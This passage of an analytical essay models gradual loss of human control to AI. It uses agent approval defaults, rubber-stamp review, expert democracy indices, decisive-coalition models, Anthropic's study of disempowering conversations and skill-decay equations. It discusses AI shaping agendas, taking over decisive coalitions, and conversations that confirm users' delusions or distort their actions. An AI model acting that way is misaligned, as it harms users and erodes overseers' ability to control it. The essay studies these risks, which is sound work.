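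In 1987, Oregon raised the fallback to at least the previous year's spending. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found in *The twilight of the setter?* that this sharply reduced the boards' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback. Any model of Oregon's school spending would include the 1987 change, which is easy to date. It would also include the district budgets of 1916, though hardly anyone who approved them can have been thinking about a school board's leverage sixty years later.

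The model also raises a problem for expiry dates, a popular safeguard that Utah included in its waiver for Doctronic. Romer and Rosenthal warned that making public programmes expire could strengthen the agencies that run them, because a legislature that can't face closing a programme may accept whatever renewal the agency proposes. Utah's officials could let the waiver lapse fairly easily while doctors were still reviewing every order. Letting a waiver lapse would be much harder if a health system had already dismissed the doctors who used to do the work.

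In the board example, this would happen without any change to the rules. Suppose refusal still leaves automation at 35%, but most of the experienced staff have left and the remaining 65% of the work is going badly. If the board now finds this as bad as a level of automation 25 points from its ideal, it will accept automation of up to 65% instead of 45%. Each resignation happened on a particular date, but none was a decision about how much to automate.

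All these results depend on the proposer's monopoly. If the board could amend the proposal, it would choose 40 whatever the fallback, so the rule on who may make amendments can matter as much as the vote. The proposer could also be an AI. RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026) points out that AI can shape which options people see without casting a vote.

### Leaving the default alone

A default takes effect when people do nothing, which they often do, whereas a fallback takes effect when they refuse a proposal. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 studies with 73,675 participants and found that making an option the default increased its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations on average (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). An effect of this size would raise uptake from half of a group, when people have to select the option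 themselves, to about three quarters when it is the default.

The effect varied a lot. Several studies found no significant effect, and two found that people were less likely to choose an option when it was the default. Defaults worked better when people saw them as a recommendation or as something they already had. The average may be too high, because journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect. When Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) corrected for this in a larger collection of experiments on defaults and other nudges, the average effect almost disappeared. It would be unwise to apply the figure of 0.68 directly to AI agents, but many people will probably leave an agent's settings as they found them.

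For an agent, the most important default is what it does when nobody answers. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 20 are harmful. Its supervisor has time to review a random 30% of them. Of those, she approves all the useful ones and catches 80% of the harmful ones. If the agent must wait for her approval, it carries out about one harmful action. If it acts unless she stops it, it carries out about 15. She is equally careful in both cases, and the difference comes from the 700 actions she never reviews.

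If the agent had to wait for approval, though, it would complete only 294 of the 980 useful actions. It would complete all 980 if it could act unless stopped. A company losing that much work would have a strong reason to change the default or press the supervisor to respond faster.

Changing the default is a decision event, just as turning on full auto-approve is. The 700 times the supervisor didn't respond are harder to classify, because each time she may have trusted the agent, been at lunch, or never seen the message. A critic who counts every silence as consent treats these three cases as the same.

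The person who sets the default may also work outside the organization that uses the agent. If a supplier's update changes an agent from waiting for approval to acting without it, thousands of customers hand over authority by not changing the setting back. An analyst could record one decision by the supplier, thousands of omissions by its customers, or both. The supplier's decision is more useful to record because the analyst could date it and estimate its effect, though she would still need to know how many customers switched the setting back.

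### Approval without review

When supervisors speed up their approvals, they still approve each action but stop checking it. ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023) describes this at a large American health insurer. Software flagged claims where the treatment did not match the insurer's list of accepted diagnoses, and doctors signed the denials in batches. Over two months in 2022, they denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At two minutes per claim, they would have taken 10,000 hours.

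Cigna disputed this account, saying that the system handled routine, low-cost procedures and did not deny anyone care because the reviews took place after treatment. This is a fair point about the harm to patients, who risked an unexpected bill rather than a missed operation, but it does not show that the doctors were deciding anything.

Formally, a doctor decided every one of these claims, so a list of decisions would contain 300,000 entries, each with a name and a date. These entries would provide almost no information, since anyone who knew what the software had flagged could have predicted the signatures. The important step came earlier, when the company let doctors sign denials in batches without opening the files. A modeller should record that step and treat the signatures as part of the software's operation.

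Slower reviewers can also defer too much. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, gave 27 radiologists breast scans with suggestions supposedly from an AI system, and made some of the suggestions wrong on purpose. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to about 46% when the suggestion was wrong. The radiologists knew they were being studied, and no patient depended on their answers, so they might do better or worse at work. But they had looked at the scans, which suggests that requiring a reviewer to open the file would not be enough to prevent this deference.

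In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users of Claude Code approved 93% of its requests for permission. This could mean that users have stopped reading the requests, or that most requests are fine.

The approval rate is consistent with each of these explanations. Suppose 5% of an agent's requests are harmful. A careful reviewer rejects all of those and another 2% that are safe, and so approves 93%. A careless reviewer who rejects 7% of requests at random also approves 93%, but stops only 7% of the harmful ones. From the approval rate alone, their employer could mistake the careless reviewer's approvals for decisions. The employer could tell the two reviewers apart by secretly adding some requests that they should reject.

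### Putting an omission in a model

Engineers already include some omissions in event trees, such as an operator's failure to open a backup valve. An analyst can define this failure in advance because a written procedure specifies that the operator should open the valve and roughly when.

A missed review can work the same way. Suppose an agency's director must review an AI agent's spending limit by 30 June, and the limit stays in force if she does not. If she misses the deadline, the agent keeps its authority because an identifiable person failed to act by a known date. An analyst could have listed this possibility a year earlier and estimated its probability from how often the agency misses other deadlines. The missed review can therefore be a branch in an event tree, even though it doesn't strictly fit the definition of a decision event, since nobody acted and authority stayed where it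 was.

Lukes helps somewhat with cases that have no deadline. He argues that a researcher can specify the consequences of inaction if someone could have acted and it is reasonably clear what would have followed. If the people involved did not know what their inaction would cause, he asks whether they could have found out. A drug company that never tested a dangerous medicine had power over its customers, because it could have run the tests. Cigarette companies did not have this kind of power over smokers before anyone suspected that smoking was harmful.

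By this standard, managers who never asked whether their staff could still do a job by hand have omitted something, because they could have found out with a one-day exercise. It is much less reasonable to say the same of an office manager who bought the first computer to print letters and did not foresee that computers would later decide the office's cases.

Even with a clear actor and a foreseeable consequence, the analyst may have to choose the date herself. If an agency can review its software whenever it likes and never does, she could record one omission for the year or one for each month. If the chance of a review is 10% each month and the months are independent, the chance that none takes place in a year is

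0.9¹² ≈ 0.28

She could enter the whole year as a single omission with a probability of 28% and get the same answer. The division is harmless if she only wants the probability, but she chose the number twelve, so it would be misleading to say that the agency made twelve decisions to leave the software alone.

Gary has this problem on a larger scale. The city's leaders could have acted on any of more than 4,700 days between 1949 and 1962, and an analyst has little reason to pick one of them as the day they failed to act. She can instead measure how long Gary went without a law of its own, and the date of East Chicago's law is a sensible place to start counting.

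## Is it better to count the steps or to measure what is left?

An analyst who cannot put a date on Gary's inaction could instead measure the pollution in its air. Air quality is a state variable, a quantity that describes a system at a given moment and can change continuously, and it can get worse in a year when nobody does anything. Analysts of gradual disempowerment can similarly either list the decision events or measure how much influence people have left.

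Hardly anyone has tried to count the steps by which people lose control to AI, or to measure how much control they have left. Political scientists have done both for democratic decline, which also tends to happen through many small changes, so their experience is a useful test of the two methods.

### Two ways to record a declining democracy

The Democratic Erosion Event Dataset (DEED) has 22,507 entries for events in 152 countries between 2000 and 2023, according to the Democratic Erosion Consortium's *Democratic Erosion Event Dataset and Autocratic Consolidation Event Dataset Codebook v.7* (2025). Coders find the events in case studies by university students and in the annual country reports of Freedom House, an American organisation that monitors political rights. They record each event's date, who was responsible and who was the target, and assign it a type. A president who denounces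 the judges is a *precursor*, which often comes before erosion, while a president who packs the court is a *symptom*, or erosion itself. Other types cover resistance to erosion and threats to the stability of autocracies.

Decision events also have an actor and a date, so DEED is close to what critics of gradual disempowerment would need to build for AI. But even DEED's categories include polarisation, media bias and party weakness, which are more like conditions than events.

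The total is also hard to interpret. The number of events in DEED nearly quadrupled from 5,985 in the previous version, mainly because coders started using the Freedom House reports. *A Guide to Measuring Democratic Erosion* (Baron, Blair and colleagues, 2024) points out that DEED does not weight events by severity, so a successful coup counts the same as a crackdown on one protest. A country can also have many events each year while staying about as undemocratic as it was.

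Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project based at the University of Gothenburg, scores each country's democracy every year. In *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*, Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues (2024) explain its electoral democracy index, which has five parts, each scored from 0 to 1. Researchers can score two of them, the share of citizens who may vote and whether officials are elected, from fairly plain facts. The other three, freedom of association, freedom of expression and clean elections, rest on experts' answers to narrower questions, such as how much vote buying took place. Several experts answer each question, and a statistical model adjusts for those who are habitually harsh or lenient and gives less weight to those who often contradict the rest.

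V-Dem combines the five parts by adding and by multiplying, then averages the two results. Suppose every part is at 0.9 and freedom of expression then falls to 0.1. With equal weights, for simplicity, the average of the parts falls only from 0.90 to 0.74, but their product falls from 0.59 to 0.07. The combined score drops from 0.75 to 0.40. Anyone who scored human control over AI would also have to choose how to combine the parts. If people kept every formal power but could no longer understand what the software was doing, an average would stay fairly high but a product would be low.

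### Are the experts too gloomy?

The V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* estimates that the level of democracy for the average person in the world has fallen back to where it was in 1978. Little and Meng (2024), in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, had already questioned whether such declines are real. They looked at facts that require little judgement, such as whether ruling parties lose elections, and found that ruling parties had been losing at a fairly constant rate since the late 1990s. Of the 234 leaders who reached a term limit between 2000 and 2018, 60 tried to get round it and 34 succeeded, with no clear trend. The number of journalists in jail had risen, but fewer were being murdered. An index combining Little and Meng's election and constitutional indicators generally kept rising after 2000, while scores based on expert judgement fell modestly.

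One possible explanation is that the experts have become stricter. In Little and Meng's model,

change in average score = real change in democracy + change in the experts' shared bias

If the average score falls by 0.03 only because the experts have become harsher by 0.03, democracy itself has not changed. Alternatively, leaders may have switched to subtler methods that only an expert would notice. Little and Meng doubt that this explains the whole gap, because subtle methods that worked should help ruling parties win more often. They claim that the evidence of a global decline is weaker than people think, but they do not claim to have shown that democracy is holding up.

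Little and Meng also use an earlier version of DEED, in which the number of events per affected country more than doubled between 2000 and 2018. They think this partly reflects more media coverage rather than rapid erosion, since the number rose much faster than even the experts' scores fell. A count of AI handovers would be open to the same doubt, because journalists and regulators have only recently started looking for them.

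Knutsen and colleagues, who work on V-Dem, replied that if experts had simply become gloomier, scores should have fallen nearly everywhere. Between 2012 and 2022, only 32 countries clearly declined, 11 clearly improved, and more than 100 showed no significant change. In the countries that declined, scores for censorship and the repression of civic groups fell more often than scores for elections. V-Dem's experts can also revise their past answers, and gloomier experts would presumably mark down earlier years too. Fewer than 1.4% of them had changed any of the relevant scores since 2019, and their changes were not consistently pessimistic.

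Knutsen and colleagues also argue that Little and Meng's facts are less objective than they look and too easy to satisfy. For one of the main sources, two coders working on the same elections agreed in 83% of cases on average. Some facts can even point the wrong way, as when Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, adopted term limits while centralising power. Leaders who know what observers count can also avoid doing it. This is a serious problem for measuring human control by simple facts. "A doctor signs every prescription" would stay true throughout the two years in which the hospital's doctors stopped reading what they signed.

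V-Dem's defenders admit that its statistical model probably could not correct the scores if all the experts on a country became stricter together. *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions* (Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues, 2025) tested for such a shift with 334 V-Dem experts, 88% of whom thought that democracy had declined worldwide. About half answered a question about the world before rating their own country. This made them significantly gloomier about their country's restaurants, but had no statistically significant effect on their ratings of its democratic trend, which were 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.35 for those who considered their own country first.

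The experiment is reassuring but fairly weak evidence. All the experts had been reading the same news for years, and changing the order of two questions could not remove that influence. Several of the researchers also work on V-Dem. Still, the claim that the experts share a pessimistic bias now has little direct support. Little and Meng have a stronger argument that the worldwide trend depends a lot on how one counts. Weighting by population makes the trend look worse and gives India and China a large influence on the result.

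### Events as a check on scores

Baron and colleagues use events to examine countries where the two kinds of score disagree. After about 2012, V-Dem's score for Turkey fell sharply while Little and Meng's index hardly changed. DEED records a violent crackdown on protesters in 2013, then a failed coup in 2016 followed by mass arrests. None of this would register in an index based on term limits and banned parties, so Baron and colleagues conclude that the index missed a real decline.

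V-Dem's score for Brazil fell after 2016, while the other index rose. Many of the events behind the gap were speeches and threats by Jair Bolsonaro, who won the presidency in 2018, and Baron and colleagues thought V-Dem's experts had probably overreacted to his words. But their data stopped in 2020. In 2025, Brazil's Supreme Court convicted Bolsonaro of plotting a coup after he lost the 2022 election, so the experts may have noticed something that was not yet on the list of completed acts.

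Event data can also distinguish countries that have the same score. One country may stay at 0.7 because nobody threatens its democracy, and another because its courts block an attack every year. *Effective Strategies to Resist Democratic Backsliding* (Friesen and Riedl, 2025) uses another event dataset to study who attacks which institutions and when resistance succeeds, which a yearly score cannot show.

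Democratic decline is probably easier to track with event lists than gradual disempowerment would be. A president who wants more power usually has to do something to get it, such as issuing a decree or replacing a judge. Nobody has to want the loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe, and much of it could happen without any act that a coder would recognise.

### Who can settle a decision?

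In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) of RAND, an American research institute, propose a way to measure the state of human control. They build on social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions, and model decisive coalitions, which are groups whose agreement is enough to settle a collective choice. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would leave it unable to settle the choice.

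They suggest tracking three things:

- how decisive coalitions are distributed, or which groups have the power to settle a choice;
- the size of the minimal coalitions;
- their composition, including how many of their members are people.

In the model, AI can reduce human agency in three ways. People may lose their places in decision-making, which Moon and Boudreaux call disenfranchisement. AI systems may gain decision-making power themselves and change who belongs to the decisive groups. Or an AI may control the agenda by shaping the options people consider. In the formal end state, a single minimal coalition can settle every choice.

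To see what these measures detect, suppose a committee of three people, Ana, Ben and Chloe, awards research grants by majority vote. Any two of them can settle a decision, so there are three minimal coalitions: Ana and Ben, Ana and Chloe, and Ben and Chloe. These coalitions have six places in total, all held by people. An AI then replaces Chloe, and later another AI replaces Ben.

| Committee | Places held by people | Minimal coalitions with no person |
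|---|---|---|
| Ana, Ben, Chloe | 6 of 6 | 0 of 3 |
| Ana, Ben, one AI | 4 of 6 | 0 of 3 |
| Ana, two AIs | 2 of 6 | 1 of 3 |
| Three AIs | 0 of 6 | 3 of 3 |

People lose the same number of seats each time, so a chart of their share would be a straight line. After Chloe is replaced with an AI, every majority still includes at least one person, and Ana and Ben can outvote the AI. Once Ben is replaced too, the AIs can award a grant that Ana opposes, and she can't award one without support from at least one of them. A list of decision events would contain two entries that differ only in name and date, although only Ben's replacement let the AIs decide alone.

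On a larger committee, the change is harder to see in the averages. With nine members and a majority of five, there are 126 minimal coalitions. After four replacements, each still includes a person. The fifth replacement makes one of them entirely AI, while people's share of the places falls from 56% to 44%.

Counting places also doesn't show how much say Ana has left, because people hold two of the six places however often the two AIs agree. Her vote decides the outcome whenever the AIs disagree. If each AI is equally likely to vote yes or no, independently of the other, they will disagree half the time, and she will have as much influence as she would beside two people who voted that way. If they are copies of one model and agree on 98% of applications, she will decide one application in fifty.

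Agenda control is even harder to see. Ana, Ben and Chloe still hold all six places on the committee even if software picks which 10 of 200 applications they consider. Boudreaux told RAND that he considers this the most subtle route, because people would not know which options the AI had left out.

Read literally, the formal end state doesn't match the loss of human control very well in this example. A committee of three AIs still has three minimal coalitions, so it has not reached the end state, though no people remain. Three people who must all agree have only one minimal coalition, yet they have lost no control to AI. The number of minimal coalitions shows only how concentrated power is, so an analyst also has to check who belongs to them.

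The coalitions in a committee with written rules are fairly easy to list, but those in an economy or a culture are much harder. A doctor who signs without reading would also count as a member of a decisive coalition. In the interview, Boudreaux suggested more practical signs to follow over time, such as how often people override AI recommendations and how long they have to decide. But override rates, like Claude Code's 93% approval rate, don't show whether people are still checking.

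### Measuring 1.5 million conversations

Researchers have already measured something like this for individual users. *Who's in Charge?*, a study led by Anthropic researchers, examined 1.5 million conversations with the company's assistant, Claude, from one week in December 2025. A small AI model first removed conversations where the issue hardly arises, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated how far each remaining conversation could distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. In a severe case, Claude might confirm a user's delusion about a government plot, or a user might let it make decisions across most of her life. Anthropic published the approximate rates:

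| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

These ratings measure potential. Users showed signs of having actually adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations, and of having acted against their own values in 0.018%. Both figures are probably too low, because people who regret following Claude's advice may never go back and tell it.

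The rates are per conversation, and the researchers could not tell which conversations came from the same person. Suppose everyone has one conversation a day. If conversations with a severe risk to beliefs are spread evenly across users, about a quarter of users will have at least one in a year. The same rate would result if one user in 1,300 had them every day and nobody else ever did. That would mean a few people were in deep trouble, rather than a large number having one bad conversation each.

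To measure the trend, the researchers used a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. The share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025. People were talking to Claude more about sensitive topics such as relationships, but the rates also rose within those topics.

The researchers applied the same rating instructions to every month, so their standards could not drift the way those of V-Dem's experts might. But the sample may have changed. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations and 50 of them (5%) are risky. If Claude then makes fewer simple mistakes and users send in 400 fewer complaints about them, the same number of risky conversations becomes 8.3% of the sample. The researchers list this as one of several possible explanations and do not choose between them.

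Users gave the potentially disempowering conversations more thumbs up than average. Their approval fell below average when they seemed to have acted against their own values, but stayed high when they had adopted false beliefs. A company that monitored only customer satisfaction could therefore easily miss the problem.

Anthropic describes most of these users as voluntarily giving up their judgement by asking questions such as "what should I do?" But asking for advice doesn't transfer any authority, so a list of decision events would show nothing happening to them.

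The study has a gap too, because its definition leaves out lost skills unless people need them to see the world accurately or act on their values. A commenter on *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage*, a post about the study, asked how the study would count good advice that slowly weakens people's habit of deciding for themselves, and suspected that this might describe most conversations. The study also measures only individuals, so it would miss a government that lost the ability to run its benefits system without AI while its citizens all still thought clearly about their own lives.

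### A quiet year in the benefits agency

Suppose the invented benefits agency holds an exercise every December to see how many days its staff would need to resume payments by hand, and also keeps a list of decision events.

| Year | Days needed | Decision events that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 9 | None |
| 2028 | 10 | Staff stop approving routine payments |
| 2029 | 16 | None |
| 2030 | 16 | Staff stop approving large payments and refusals |

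The agency lost most of its ability in 2029, when several experienced people retired and their replacements had never processed a routine payment. The approvals it dropped in 2030 made no difference to the exercise because staff had already stopped checking those files properly. But someone who had only the list would think 2029 was uneventful and 2030 was the worst year.

Someone who had only the exercise results would know that 2029 was bad but not why. She might blame a software fault, or miss the connection with the approvals that the agency had dropped the year before. To work out what to change, she would need both the list and the staff records. But if the agency could keep only the list or the exercise, the exercise would be the better choice, because nothing in the list would lead anyone to look at 2029.

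## Can a risk model follow control that erodes continuously?

In 2029, the benefits agency lost most of its ability to resume payments by hand, though it made no recorded decision that year. To reproduce that year, a risk model would need both dated events, such as the agency dropping an approval in 2028, and a state variable that keeps changing between them.

Nuclear engineers have worked on such models since the early 1980s and call the method dynamic probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). *Dynamic PRA for Nuclear Power Plants*, an opinion paper by Siu for NRC staff, defines it as PRA that explicitly models the forces acting on a plant and the plant's response over time. In a conventional event tree, operators either act in time or don't, and engineers work out separately how much time the operators have. A dynamic model calculates temperatures and pressures as the accident unfolds, so the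 operators' chance of acting can depend on what their instruments show at that moment.

This matters most when people switch off a safeguard on purpose. Siu points out that operators did so in all three major nuclear accidents. They cut back the emergency water at Three Mile Island, disabled an automatic shutdown signal at Chernobyl and isolated a cooling system at Fukushima. Conventional studies rarely include such acts, because the acts seem too improbable to anyone who can't see the situation that led to them. Managers who stop requiring human sign-off also remove a working safeguard, often because last year's figures looked good.

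### Trees that branch over time

Acosta and Siu (1993), in *Dynamic event trees in accident sequence analysis*, describe an event tree that can branch at many points in time. At each time step, a computer calculates the plant's physical state and checks whether the accident has ended. If it hasn't, the computer adds branches for the ways the equipment might change and the ways the operators might change their diagnosis, their plans or how well they are working. Each branch gets a probability that depends on everything that has happened so far. Acosta and Siu used the method to study a burst tube in a steam generator.

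These trees grow quickly. Two systems that can each be working or broken have four joint states, so a tree that includes all of them at every step has 4 branches after one step, 16 after two and more than a million after ten. In the benefits agency, managers could drop each of five approvals in any of ten years, or never. That gives 11⁵ = 161,051 possible histories, compared with 32 combinations of kept and dropped approvals if the analyst ignores the dates.

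Acosta and Siu keep the tree manageable by cutting very unlikely branches and merging similar ones, but both shortcuts are risky for a gradual process. If all 161,051 histories were equally likely, each would have a probability of about 0.0006%, and an analyst who discarded those below 0.001% would discard them all. Merging can remove what she wants to study. Acosta and Siu note that if she treats scenarios as similar whenever their equipment is in the same condition, the dynamic tree becomes much like a conventional one. Similarly, if she merges all histories in which the agency has dropped the same approvals, she loses track of how long its staff have gone without practice.

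She can avoid building the tree by simulating thousands of random histories and counting how many end badly. Devooght and Smidts (1996) compared this approach with a tree-building method on a simple test problem. For the same accuracy, the simulation was much less sensitive to the size of the problem.

### Branching at any moment

Real systems can change at any moment, not just at fixed time steps. Devooght and Smidts (1992) worked out the mathematics of such changes for a reactor. They describe the reactor by a set of physical quantities *x*, such as temperature, and the condition *i* of its components. The laws of physics determine the path *x* follows until a breakdown, a control action or a human error moves it onto another. Their equations give the probability of finding the reactor in any state at any time, and in one form they are equivalent to an event tree that branches continuously.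 A related equation gives the chance that the reactor will leave its safe region, and how long that takes on average.

Mathematicians call this kind of model a piecewise-deterministic Markov process. *Optimal stopping for the predictive maintenance of a structure subject to corrosion* (2011) lists its three ingredients:

- a *flow*, the smooth path that the quantity follows between jumps;
- a *jump intensity*, which sets how often jumps happen;
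- a *jump kernel*, which gives the probabilities of where the process lands after a jump.

A crack in a metal part, for example, lengthens smoothly until it reaches material with different properties, where its growth rate suddenly changes. The part fails once the crack reaches a critical length. *Bridging Impulse Control of Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes and Markov Decision Processes* (2025) explains that smooth equations alone would miss the sudden changes, while a short list of discrete states would describe the growth too crudely.

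Ordinary event trees are a special case of this theory. Izquierdo, Melendez and Devooght (1996) proved that they follow rigorously from it only if every transition depends on the current values of the physical quantities, as when a valve opens at a set pressure. An agency's managers have no such trigger, because a budget or an election may determine when they drop an approval. The proof therefore doesn't justify an event tree of their decisions, though one could still be a useful approximation. According to Labeau and Izquierdo (2005), the theory also assumes that a system changes instantly when it crosses a set value. Organisations seldom react that fast.

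### One approval a year

A small model shows what the continuous part adds. Take a larger benefits agency with ten sign-offs. Let *h* be the ability of its staff to take the work back from software, starting at 1, and let *n* be the number of sign-offs that managers have removed. Suppose that each removal costs the staff 4% of their remaining ability per year:

dh/dt = −0.04nh

Suppose also that recovery fails once *h* falls below 0.5, because too few people could still teach the others. All these numbers are invented.

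While *n* stays the same, the equation has a simple solution:

h(t) = h₀ × e^(−0.04nt)

The total decline therefore depends only on the number of removed sign-offs multiplied by the years they have been gone. Three sign-offs missing for two years do as much damage as two missing for three. Ability reaches 0.5 when this running total, in "sign-off years", satisfies

0.04 × total = ln 2 ≈ 0.693, so total ≈ 17.3

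If managers remove one sign-off at the start of each year, the total grows by 1 sign-off year in the first year, 2 in the second, and so on, reaching 15 by the end of the fifth. After they remove the sixth sign-off, the 2.3 sign-off years still needed accumulate at 6 a year, which takes 0.39 years. Ability therefore crosses 0.5 after 5.4 years, almost five months after the sixth removal.

Suppose managers stop after the third removal, at the start of year three. The total is then 3 sign-off years and rises by 3 a year. The remaining 14.3 sign-off years accumulate over another 4.8 years, so ability crosses the line after 6.8 years with no further decision.

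| End of year | Sign-offs removed, one each year | Ability | Sign-offs removed, stopping at three | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.96 | 1 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.89 | 2 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.79 | 3 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.67 | 3 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.55 | 3 | 0.62 |
| 6 | 6 | 0.43 | 3 | 0.55 |
| 7 | 7 | 0.33 | 3 | 0.49 |

The managers gain less than a year and a half by stopping after removing three sign-offs. A list of decisions would contain three entries and then nothing for almost five years, by the end of which the agency could no longer recover. A conventional event tree that ended in "three sign-offs removed" would put year three and year seven in the same box, even though the staff could still take the work back in year three but not in year seven.

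The systems in engineers' own examples can usually tolerate more failures than the agency can. *Monte-Carlo acceleration* (2017) deals with industrial systems in which physical quantities can reach the dangerous region only after enough components have broken. In the agency, removing one sign-off would be enough to reach the dangerous region if nobody did anything for 17 years.

Critics of gradual disempowerment can correctly reply that somebody could have acted during the empty years. The model makes this reply more useful because it gives the failure to act a deadline, which omissions usually lack. The managers have 4.8 years after the third removal in which to act, so an analyst could put "nobody acts by then" into an event tree.

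### What restoring skills would change

The obvious remedy is to put the sign-offs back. In the equation above this only stops the decline, because *n* becomes zero and *h* stays where it is. If managers restored all three at the end of year five, ability would remain at 0.62. Real staff would probably relearn something by checking files again, and the agency could also train them. Suppose that practice and training rebuild a share *r* of the lost ability each year:

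dh/dt = −0.04nh + r(1 − h)

Ability now levels off where the two terms balance, at

h = r / (r + 0.04n)

This is above 0.5 only if *r* is greater than 0.04*n*. With three sign-offs removed, the agency has to rebuild more than 12% of the lost ability each year. A programme that rebuilt 15% would hold ability at 0.56 indefinitely, even if the managers never restored any sign-offs. If they removed six in total, ability would sink towards 0.38, and the same programme would only delay the fall below 0.5. Managers who approved the training budget and the removals at separate meetings could easily miss that the programme was no longer enough.

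Nobody can say in advance when an agency will start such a programme, and here the random jumps become useful. Suppose that after the third removal, managers start the 15% programme at an average rate of 0.1 a year. The chance that they fail to start it within the 4.8 years is

e^(−0.1 × 4.8) ≈ 0.62

If regular exercises made them notice sooner and raised the rate to 0.25 a year, the chance would fall to about 0.30. The analyst now has a probability of permanent loss for a period in which the agency removes nothing.

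### Adding the organisation to the accident

The benefits agency's ability is a single number, but engineers have tried to model a whole organisation's decline and connect it to accidents. Mohaghegh-Ahmadabadi's FAA-sponsored dissertation, *On the Theoretical Foundations and Principles of Organizational Safety Risk Analysis* (2007), does this for airline maintenance. It uses system dynamics, which represents an organisation as quantities that rise and fall, with feedback and delays between them. In the model, an airline's financial stress, its safety culture and the condition of its maintenance workers change over time. These feed a Bayesian network that estimates how well the maintenance unit does its job, and that estimate changes the probabilities in fault trees and accident diagrams. *Incorporating organizational factors into Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA) of complex socio-technical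 systems* (2009) presents the combined method.

This model is probably the closest engineers have come to the kind needed to analyze gradual disempowerment. In it, money troubles can raise the risk of an accident for years before any component fails, and the system dynamics part represents the feedback loops that an ordinary Bayesian network can't.

The dissertation also shows how delays can mislead an analyst. An earlier study by D. Golbe found no significant link between US airlines' profits and their safety. Mohaghegh-Ahmadabadi objected that Golbe had compared each year's profits with the same year's accidents, although financial trouble probably takes time to affect maintenance. An analyst who compared each year's removals at the smaller benefits agency with the same year's loss might likewise conclude that removals do no harm, because the agency's recovery time rose most in a year when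 it dropped no approvals.

Mohaghegh-Ahmadabadi listed as open questions how long financial distress takes to affect an airline's safety culture and how severe the distress has to be. For the links between personnel practices and workers' knowledge and abilities, she relied on one psychologist's published research and personal judgement. Airlines at least have accident records to check such a model against, but nobody has a record of countries that permanently lost control to AI.

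### Doctors before and after

Researchers can measure how well people work without AI, though. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, looked for direct evidence that doctors lose skills after using AI and found one study, by Budzyń and colleagues (2025). They examined colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced software to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. Doctors still did some procedures without the software, so the researchers could compare their unaided work in the three months before and after it was introduced.

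The researchers measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one growth that can become cancer. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found such a growth in 226 of 795 procedures before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4%). The drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

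The study didn't randomly assign procedures to the two periods, so the patients may have differed, or detection may have been falling anyway. Two short periods in one country also can't rule out a seasonal effect or establish a long-term rate. The doctors' detection rate fell to about 79% of its earlier level. If it kept falling at that pace, less than 40% would remain after a year, but it may equally have dropped once and then stayed level.

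The study also suggests that the agency equation uses the wrong cause. The software offered suggestions, and the doctors kept full authority over every examination. They had lost no sign-offs, so *n* was zero and the equation would predict no decline. A better model might make ability depend on how much of their work people do with AI's help. It could still include removed sign-offs, but mainly as one cause of reduced practice.

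AI can also improve people's skills. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), doctors who had trained with detection software did better when they later worked independently than doctors who had trained conventionally. The study was retrospective and covered only six doctors, so it is weaker evidence than Budzyń and colleagues' study of 19. The two are compatible, because beginners may learn from the software where to look, while experts who already know may start to look less carefully. Such learning would make the erosion rate in the agency's equation negative for new staff.

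### Formal accounts of handing decisions to AI

Several recent papers use equations to describe people losing control to AI, but only some of these equations produce results that anyone could check. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, comes closest to a working model. Sahoo argues that institutions chase visible crises, neglect slower problems and hand more decisions to AI, until their staff can no longer challenge it. The central equation, in slightly simplified notation, is

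Cₜ₊₁ = Cₜ × (1 − 0.08Dₜ − 0.09Uₜ)

Here *C* is human decision-making capacity, *D* is the share of decisions that an institution delegates to AI, and *U* is 1 in a year when the capacity goes unused and 0 otherwise. An institution that delegates half its decisions and keeps using its capacity loses 4% of that capacity a year, which halves it in about 17 years. If the institution delegates every decision and stops using its capacity, it loses 17% a year, and the capacity halves in under four years.

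Sahoo estimates that institutions would pass the point of no return after 15–20 years, or after 40–50 years with much lower rates of loss and 8–12 with much higher ones. Because every version reaches the same end, Sahoo considers the conclusion robust and the timing uncertain. However, nothing in the equation can raise capacity, so any institution that always delegates some fixed share of its decisions will eventually fall below any threshold, whatever the rates are. All three versions reach the same end because they share this assumption, so the shared result isn't evidence about real institutions. (The agency model has the same flaw until it includes *r*.) Sahoo also reports that a full set of reforms would let capacity recover, which this equation can't produce.

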